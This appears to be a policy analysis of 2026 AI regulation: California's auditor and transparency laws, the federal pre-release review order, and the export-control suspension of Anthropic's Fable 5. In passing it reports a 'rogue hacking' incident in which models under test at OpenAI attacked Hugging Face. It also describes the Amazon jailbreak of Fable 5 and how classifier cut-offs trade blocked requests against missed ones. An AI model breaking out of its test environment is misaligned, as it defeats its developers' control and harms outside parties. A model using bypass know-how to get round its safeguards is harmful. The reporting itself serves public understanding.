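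On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws regulating AI auditors in California, although the state did not yet require anyone to hire one. AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would affect their judgement, and they must keep their records for ten years. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-approved auditors, called independent verification organisations.

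Audits are voluntary. Developers' incentive to get one is legal protection, because a court hearing a claim about harm from a model can consider the audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* quotes the law's vague wording, which makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. A company with weak safeguards might gain some protection by hiring a lenient auditor, unless the state is strict about which auditors it approves.

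Nine days later Newsom ordered officials to implement both laws faster. The officials have until May 2027 to publish the criteria for approved auditors and until December 2027 to open the registry. Newsom also asked four experts whether California should go further, and on 18 November they recommended several duties that he had rejected when he vetoed SB 1047.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Panel's proposals, November 2026 |
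|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Developer's own plan, with a state board | Developer's own framework | Minimum standards from the state |
| Outside audit | Required | Voluntary | Required |
| Emergency shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No duty | Developer must show it can do so, and the state may order it |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 48 hours |

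The panel would also let the state limit the use of AI to design new AI models. An employee of METR, the testing organisation, told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs will work with them again. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that the panel suggested officials might assign auditors to companies. Assignment would stop companies from choosing a gentler auditor, which a registry alone could not do. None of these proposals was law by December.

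### Attempts to override the states

Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 to block state AI laws. A ten-year ban on state regulation of AI failed in July. That autumn, supporters tried to add a ban to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general objected (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress passed the bill without the ban.

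On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

Supporters of federal pre-emption argue that companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. Anthropic backed SB 53 but also preferred a single federal approach. Wiener replied that it was "absurd" to do nothing in Washington and tell the states to do nothing as well, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The case for pre-emption would be much stronger if Congress had a safety law to replace the states' laws. SB 53 allows for such a law. It lets California accept an equivalent federal reporting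 rule in place of its own, and any part of it that conflicts with federal law gives way.

### Whether developers changed their practices

The clearest effects are in the documents that developers publish. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. Anthropic plainly wrote it because of the law, though the company had been publishing its own safety framework since 2023. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. SB 53 did not prevent this, because the law lets a developer change its promises as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons on time.

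SB 53 restricts the excuses that developers used in 2025, when Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental to explain its late model card and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The law uses a computing-power threshold to determine which models are covered, and it treats a model as released once outsiders can use it for anything beyond developing or evaluating it. A large developer that repeated Google's delay with a model above the threshold would risk a penalty. It could still argue that an updated model was not "substantially modified", since each company explains in its own framework how it makes that judgement.

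Nobody outside government can tell how many incidents developers have reported to California. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state was not due to start producing anonymised summaries until January 2027. The official reporting system was not ready in February 2026, so developers had to use contact details on the responsible state agency's website (Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*).

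### The first alleged breach

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company rated "High" for cybersecurity under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people or sabotaging research, for models with that rating, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

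OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the system card. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the company had no definitive test for this ability and relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said he did not find the original wording ambiguous.

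SB 53 lets a company defend a misleading statement by showing that it was reasonable and made in good faith, but offers no such defence for failing to follow the company's framework. Whether OpenAI sincerely believed its interpretation would therefore matter less than what the framework meant, and a clarification published with the model came late to settle that meaning. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no public penalty followed.

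The dispute also shows that companies have an incentive to make their safety frameworks vague, because breaches of precise promises are easier to prove. Even before these laws, SaferAI had found most frameworks too vague to check. If the attorney general punishes only clear breaches, lawyers will have good reason to make the next versions vaguer. Minimum standards from the state would reduce that incentive.

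### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The state's first major case against a frontier developer over such an incident relied on older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, two months after sending the company an investigative subpoena. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). He also alleged that OpenAI had misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

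Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, a claim against conduct that endangers the community (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). None of the reported claims is based on SB 53. He is seeking $2,500 for each violation, the profits from the alleged practices, and a court order requiring OpenAI to monitor its models and secure its test environments (Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026); Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

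The choice of law points to the limits of SB 53, which sets no standard for a secure test environment and whose enforcement section provides only for penalties. If Bonta wins a court order on test security, the order would change safety work more directly than any disclosure duty has.

OpenAI had asked for a tougher SB 53 in August, after the attack. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for signs that they might break into other companies' systems, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This was a change from its opposition in 2024. OpenAI had by then promised better monitoring, and a law would make its competitors pay for the same precautions.

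### Do the rules favour large companies?

The argument that safety laws protect incumbents rests partly on fixed costs. A report on a model takes about as much work at a small company as at a large one, but the large company can spread the cost over far more revenue. Incumbents may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns against letting AI companies form a "safety cartel". Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* also quotes Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, who found the timing of calls to slow AI development "very suspicious" because cheap Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American labs. Both von Thun and Loke accept that the companies' safety concerns are at least partly sincere.

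SB 53 is a poor example of such a cartel. A company with under $500 million in revenue need only provide basic information about a new model, report critical incidents, be honest about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers. The frontier rules don't apply to developers whose models are trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. OpenAI also opposed the earlier bill, which would be surprising if it expected regulation to protect it.

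The objection has more force in Europe. The Act's threshold is ten times lower, it has no revenue floor, and its exemptions for open models do not extend to those with systemic risk. A young company that publishes a powerful model must meet nearly the same safety duties as Google. The defence is that a dangerous model is just as dangerous when its developer is small, and copies of an open model cannot be recalled. That justifies applying the safety duties to small developers, but complying is still expensive. Compulsory audits would add to the expense, especially while qualified auditors are few and can set their own prices.

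### Do they take staff away from safety research?

No developer has published how much money or staff time either law requires, and there is no reliable outside estimate. The complaint about paperwork is still plausible. After a serious incident, a developer may have to check whether it meets three different definitions, with reporting deadlines of 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York from 2027, and as little as two days under the European Code. This could take time from the people who understand the incident best, who should be fixing it.

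In a 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked California to avoid duplication by treating companies that meet federal or European safety standards as complying with the state's rules (Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch* summarises the request). The legislature accepted the idea only for federal rules on incident reporting, but it also let companies use their existing system cards. SB 813 requires officials to accept earlier audits of the same matters. These provisions probably keep the extra work modest for companies that already wrote such documents, while much of the work for other companies is what the law was meant to bring about.

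American companies and politicians also often complain that Europeans get new models late. This complaint is harder to assess because they rarely name a model that the AI Act's safety duties delayed. In the best-known case, Meta withheld from the EU a model that could interpret images. That was in 2024, before the duties for general-purpose models applied, and Meta's dispute with regulators was under data protection law, over using Europeans' personal data for training.

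### Do they only codify existing practice?

California's legislators conceded much of this point in SB 53, which says the major developers had already established safety frameworks voluntarily. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made the same point more bluntly when he accused OpenAI of a breach. He said the law requires a company to choose its own safety plan, be honest about it and follow it, but lets the company change the plan as needed.

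Legislators reply that some developers reported inconsistently, and that a promise is worth more when a court can enforce it. The late and missing safety reports of 2025 support their case. SB 53 also added duties that few companies had taken on, including legal protection for safety staff who speak up and regular reports to the state on internal use. The EU added outside evaluation supervised by a regulator.

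Like the earlier pledges, these duties should change least at Anthropic and OpenAI. The law could still help if commercial pressure later tempts them to do less, but only while the promise stays in the framework.

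## April to June 2026: Washington turns to reviewing models before release

The Trump administration had spent more than a year removing demands on AI developers. By June 2026 it was asking them to let officials examine their most capable models before release. The change followed Anthropic's announcement in April of a model that was unusually good at hacking. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk a month earlier.

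### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not offer it to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in every major operating system and web browser, and could write exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break in. One of the flaws was 27 years old and in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

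Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting software flaws than Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In a wider test on open-source software, Opus 4.6 could crash programs but never took full control of one, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs.

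Anthropic ran these tests itself, and outsiders could check few of the findings because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

The hacking ability of Anthropic's model came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically to hack. Every frontier lab was pursuing these improvements, so officials could expect similar models from other companies soon. OpenAI announced its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

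### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. It chose this over a public release to give defenders a head start. Amazon Web Services, for example, ran the model on its critical code. Carlini and colleagues expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but warned that attackers could have the advantage in the short run if frontier labs released them carelessly.

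Anthropic adopted this substantial safeguard before the government had a formal process for reviewing such a model. Anthropic said at the time that it had been discussing the model's cyber abilities with American officials, according to SecurityBrief US, but Fortune (2026) described the restriction as voluntary.

Officials may have had more say over Glasswing's expansion. The law firm Jones Walker mentions an administration action on 30 April that blocked one. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, after several weeks of work with partners and the US government. If Jones Walker is right, officials were already deciding who could use the model a month before any order gave them a role in such decisions. The evidence for the block is weak, since it comes from one firm's passing remark. A block would have had mixed effects on safety. Fewer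 users meant fewer chances for the model to leak. But the first 50 members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and the organisations still waiting could not use the model to search their own code.

### Why the administration changed its mind

Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* credits Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber with reshaping the administration's approach to AI, and the dates support this. Concern about Mythos also fitted the administration's existing views unusually well. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as hacking, so an official could worry about Mythos without accepting the broader AI safety arguments the administration had rejected.

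Mythos was one of several influences on the administration. The president had published a national cyber strategy in March, before Anthropic announced the model. In May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's political movement urged him to make testing compulsory (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Inside the government, a faction that reportedly included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the risks of frontier models seriously.

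### The testing agreements of 5 May

The first formal step was to expand voluntary testing. On 5 May CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed in 2024, renegotiated theirs to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the president's AI Action Plan. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering requiring government clearance for new models.

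Developers may give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Tests of these versions measure what an attacker could do after bypassing the safeguards, and tests of the public version show how well those safeguards work.

Some of the testing can take place in classified settings, where evaluators can use secret knowledge of how foreign governments attack networks but cannot tell the public much about what they find.

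CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it had published only a few results, such as its evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Outsiders therefore could not tell how many of the evaluations had led a developer to fix something. The centre's leadership was also unsettled. Chris Fall had just become director after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out after four days.

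Axios called the new agreements a sharp change for the White House. CAISI had kept testing models throughout 2025, and the agreements extended that work to three more companies.

### A signing ceremony called off

Meanwhile the White House was drafting an executive order. An early version would have made review compulsory, according to reports cited in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By May the draft made review voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days to examine a model before its developer shared it more widely. Some people in the industry wanted to cut this to 14 days.

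On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Trump had spoken between Wednesday night and Thursday morning with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as the president's AI adviser in March. Semafor reported that the three men had persuaded the White House to stop the order. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and one of Axios's sources gave a simpler reason, that Trump "just hates regulation". The industry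 was divided, since OpenAI and Anthropic had supported voluntary review.

Sacks reportedly relayed fears that a voluntary system would become a licensing requirement in practice and slow American companies down. Musk's xAI had agreed to voluntary government testing only 16 days earlier, which suggests that the objection was more to a fixed procedure with a long waiting period than to testing itself.

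Some objections were practical. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. Under a 90-day window, CAISI might have had to review them all at once. Axios's industry source also asked whether a developer could share a model with allied governments for their own safety tests while American officials were examining it. Nobody had explained why the Treasury would lead work on software flaws, which usually falls to the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) and standards institute.

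Trump signed the order on 2 June, twelve days late. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to the draft Politico published on 22 May. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), identified two notable changes. The review period fell from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, joined the list of officials to consult.

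The shorter window leaves less time to find and fix flaws. More companies may also take part because of it, in which case officials would see more models but have less time with each. The order's critics got the window shortened, but they did not stop the government from setting up a review process.

### How review works under the order

The signed order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets developers ask the government whether a model they are finishing, such as one that is good at hacking, counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials measure the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service, then consults other officials and decides whether the model passes the threshold.

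If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners use the model to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, such as power and banking systems, before others can use the model to attack those systems.

This is close to Project Glasswing, except that the government is the first user and helps choose the others. The 30-day period comes before release to trusted partners, though many news reports described it as a review before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no limit on how long the partners have the model to themselves, and that a developer and the government could agree never to release it to anyone else.

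The order gives officials no power to stop a release and sets no penalty for a company that does not take part. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. Just Security argues that the administration gave up little with this concession, because it could not have created a licence without a law to base it on, and the order cites none. But mandatory reporting was also an alternative to a voluntary scheme. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report their test results but did not make them wait for approval, so it gave officials a right to information that the new order does not.

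The new order improves on Biden's in another respect, because its threshold depends on what a model can do rather than on the computing power used to train it. However, officials can apply the threshold only once a model is capable enough to test, and the order does not cover the developer's own use of a model before release.

The order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, in voluntary cooperation with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search so that teams do not scan the same code, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which to fix first. The need was clear in April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview was finding flaws far faster than anyone could patch them. If the clearinghouse works, it will reduce the harm that a dangerous model can do, including a model whose developer ignored the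 review process, though it will not make the models themselves safer.

### A finished framework that stayed secret

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. A White House official told Semafor that they finished on time (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Officials briefed the companies on 4 August. People familiar with the plans said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting, although the order had called for a framework designed "with AI developers". The White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic.

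The government did not publish the framework. Semafor's sources expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* relays what people familiar with the matter told Politico, that the framework would cover only the top products of American developers and exempt cheaper ones. This narrow scope would keep the number of reviews manageable. It would also leave out Chinese models that Americans can download. CAISI can test those models without an agreement but cannot prevent their release.

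On 10 September the framework was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and that the process was "productive". He did not say whether OpenAI changed anything because of what the reviewers found, which outsiders would need to know to judge the review's effect on safety.

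By then the framework's secrecy was also in dispute. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework and criticism from the watchdog group Protect Democracy.

### What should be secret

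The government has good reasons to keep part of a cyber benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a list of what the NSA considers dangerous would interest foreign intelligence services. Semafor's columnist adds that officials may want advance knowledge of new models for their own attacks as well as for defence, and would naturally keep that private.

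Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the government could classify the details an attacker could use and still publish its definition of a covered model and its general criteria. Without that information, the public cannot judge whether the reviewers are competent, or whether a company passed because it has friends in the White House. The argument is persuasive, since CAISI's predecessor published its methods and scores for OpenAI's o1 in 2024, including results on hacking, without any known harm.

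Secrecy also affects competition. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), large developers attended the briefing, while open-source developers were largely left out. A company that has not seen the terms cannot sensibly decide whether to join. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and a security firm without early access to a new model may lose business to one that has it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) denies that the administration is picking winners and losers. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the process against companies they are in conflict with. Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon supports his concern.

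### Risks other than hacking

The order's threshold is based only on cyber capability. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not be covered even if it deceived the people who oversee it or could help an untrained person grow a pathogen. In September Anthropic reported that it had already shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

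There are still practical reasons to start with hacking. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so evaluators can measure progress with some confidence. Early access also helps defenders, who can patch a flaw within weeks, whereas a month's warning about a new pathogen would not be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

CAISI's agreements fill part of the gap, since its work covers biological and chemical weapons. But a company can meet the order's terms without letting anyone test for those dangers, and officials told to concentrate on hacking may spend less time on them. Loss of control gets little attention under either arrangement.

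### Who joins a voluntary scheme

Frazier and Rozenshtein defended the draft in May, before the review period was cut from 90 days. They accepted that the wait would hurt a company racing its competitors and that officials might abuse their say over trusted partners, but thought the threat of AI-assisted hacking justified accepting both. They argued that without an agreed process, the government would still get access to models through private calls, on terms that changed from case to case, and would write rules in a panic after a serious attack.

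Their case is strongest for companies that already cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic favoured review and had let government evaluators test their models since 2024, so the order probably added little testing at either. On the day Trump signed it, OpenAI published its own policy paper, and one of its executives told Politico that the company would push for compulsory evaluations. Just Security sees this as an attempt by a leading company to secure its position. A company already paying for tests that a rival could skip would also want them to be compulsory.

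The companies that most need an outside review have the most reason to avoid one, and the order does not require them to take part. Social pressure might persuade them. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, advised developers that taking part could become an industry norm, and customers such as banks may come to expect it. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, which disclaimed compulsory powers over releases, the government used export law against Anthropic's newest models. This gave developers another reason to stay on good terms with the reviewers.

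## June and July 2026: the government holds back Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two models it had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies because the White House had asked it to limit the initial release. US officials had not openly changed a release this directly before. The Commerce Department's order also led Anthropic to change a safeguard, though the change probably did not make anyone much safer.

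### One model under two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to find flaws in important software. Fable 5 was for the general public, with safeguards meant to stop it from doing that kind of work.

In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cyber safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added safety classifiers, and looked for patterns of misuse afterwards. It also began keeping customers' Fable data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, a change that it admitted had drawbacks with customers.

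Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had already spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden hacking tasks. No law required the government to approve the release, but a person close to the company told Reuters that it had done so after this testing, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

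### The Amazon report and the letter

Soon after the launch, officials learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified a number of software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Researchers at several other companies had also got past the safeguards, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS.

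The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House about the safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would not confirm or deny this to Congress in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

Officials seem to have asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily before issuing the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted such requests. CNAS likewise writes that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the flaw and disable access. But Reuters' source dated the government's first contact to 12 June, the day of the order, which would have left Anthropic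 only hours to respond.

In a letter that arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the wording, and Reuters reported that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

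### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Export law mostly deals with things that leave the country, but it also covers "deemed exports" of technology. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its office, the law treats this as an export to India. Lutnick's letter covered deemed exports, so it applied to foreign users in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees.

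To block only the users the order covered, Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality as well as location. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Many people also use Claude through other companies' products. The National Law Review points out that a company's internal tools may send requests to a model automatically, so a foreign employee could use Fable without logging in to it. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers that evening. Its older models stayed available.

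HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* identifies two powers that Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because a foreign military intelligence service might use its product. Officials call this notice an "is informed" letter because the licence requirement begins when BIS informs the company. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the 2018 power before.

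These powers probably do not cover a model like Fable. A customer sends text to a data centre and gets text back, while the model weights stay where they are. Export specialists told Reuters that the regulations do not control this kind of remote access. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS authority over it, which suggests that many members thought the agency lacked that authority. The bill then went to a Senate committee (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*).

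An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers another theory, that each answer from the model is an export. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular answers. No court settled the question, because Anthropic complied and the department withdrew the order within three weeks.

Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether he had followed the steps in the 2018 law, which include consulting other agencies and notifying the public. They also asked whether anyone had invited Anthropic to fix the problem first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that "is informed" letters did not need such a review.

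### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government gave few reasons in public. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, but his letter gave no evidence. Kessler said that the order followed an evaluation of the risks of the model spreading, and named CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions a report, based on anonymous sources, that officials feared a China-linked group would use the bypass to reach Mythos's abilities.

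Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the best argument for the order. It argues that if officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. Nobody can take back information a model has already given an attacker. Officials may not have known on the first evening how far the jailbreak went, but they knew that Fable shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people.

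Anthropic replied that the bypass exposed no unusual capabilities. It reported that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. In its view, Fable's safeguards had let through some routine defensive work that they were meant to block only as a precaution.

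Anthropic had an interest in making this claim, because it wanted its best product back on sale and was preparing to offer shares to the public. But anyone with the Amazon report could check the claim by giving the same tasks to the same models. If it is true, it is a strong answer to Lutnick, because a Chinese intelligence service gains nothing by tricking Fable into work that Kimi already does.

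More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that at least 100 people had raised concerns in a letter to officials by late June. Some of them presumably wanted to use the model, but they are also well placed to recognise when a model gives dangerous help with hacking.

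Releasing Fable may have been unwise even if the bypass was harmless. Officials could reasonably have seen a bypass so soon after launch as a warning of worse ones, and Anthropic had written that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. But the risk of worse bypasses is an argument for more testing before the launch, and if Reuters' source is right, officials had tested the model and let the launch go ahead.

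### The settlement

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June and then spoke with them almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. BIS had decided that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it.

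Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after almost three weeks offline. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

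By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new safety classifier. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. This figure covers only that technique and does not measure how well Fable resists untried ones. Anthropic also admitted that the classifier wrongly blocks more requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

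Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate, so CAISI's assessment was probably not the reason for the order.

There is good evidence that the government caused the change in safeguards. The new classifier followed within three weeks of the order, and it targets the behaviour in the report that worried officials. Anthropic thought that behaviour was harmless, so without the order it probably would not have hurried to block it, especially with a classifier that disrupted paying customers' programming work. But if Anthropic was right about the bypass, the new classifier prevented very little harm.

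### What a wider blocking margin costs

A classifier cannot be certain whether a request is harmful. Put simply, it gives each request a risk score and blocks everything above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin, and made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

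A wide margin also limits the damage from a jailbreak that makes requests look slightly safer, because only requests near the cut-off will get past it, and those are mostly harmless. Anthropic says the Amazon bypass was a jailbreak of this kind.

The table shows the trade-off with invented numbers. In it, Fable gets 100,000 computer security requests in a day, 99,000 from defenders and 1,000 from attackers.

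| Safety margin (all figures invented) | Harmful requests missed | Defensive requests blocked | Extra defensive requests blocked for each extra harmful one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100 | 1,980 | |
| Wide | 10 | 11,880 | 110 |
| Very wide | 5 | 29,700 | 3,564 |

Moving from the narrow margin to the wide one stops 90 more harmful requests and blocks 9,900 more defensive ones, or 110 defensive requests for each harmful one. That may be worthwhile if one harmful answer could help someone break into a hospital. Blocked defenders still get help, because Anthropic's system passes their requests to the older Opus 4.8. Moving to the very wide margin stops only five more harmful requests and blocks another 17,820 defensive ones. Some of those defenders would have found a flaw that now stays open. Blocking a request also achieves almost nothing if the attacker can get the same answer from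 another company's model.

A developer that fears another order will probably choose a wider margin than this comparison justifies, because officials hear about jailbreaks but not about repairs that defenders failed to make.

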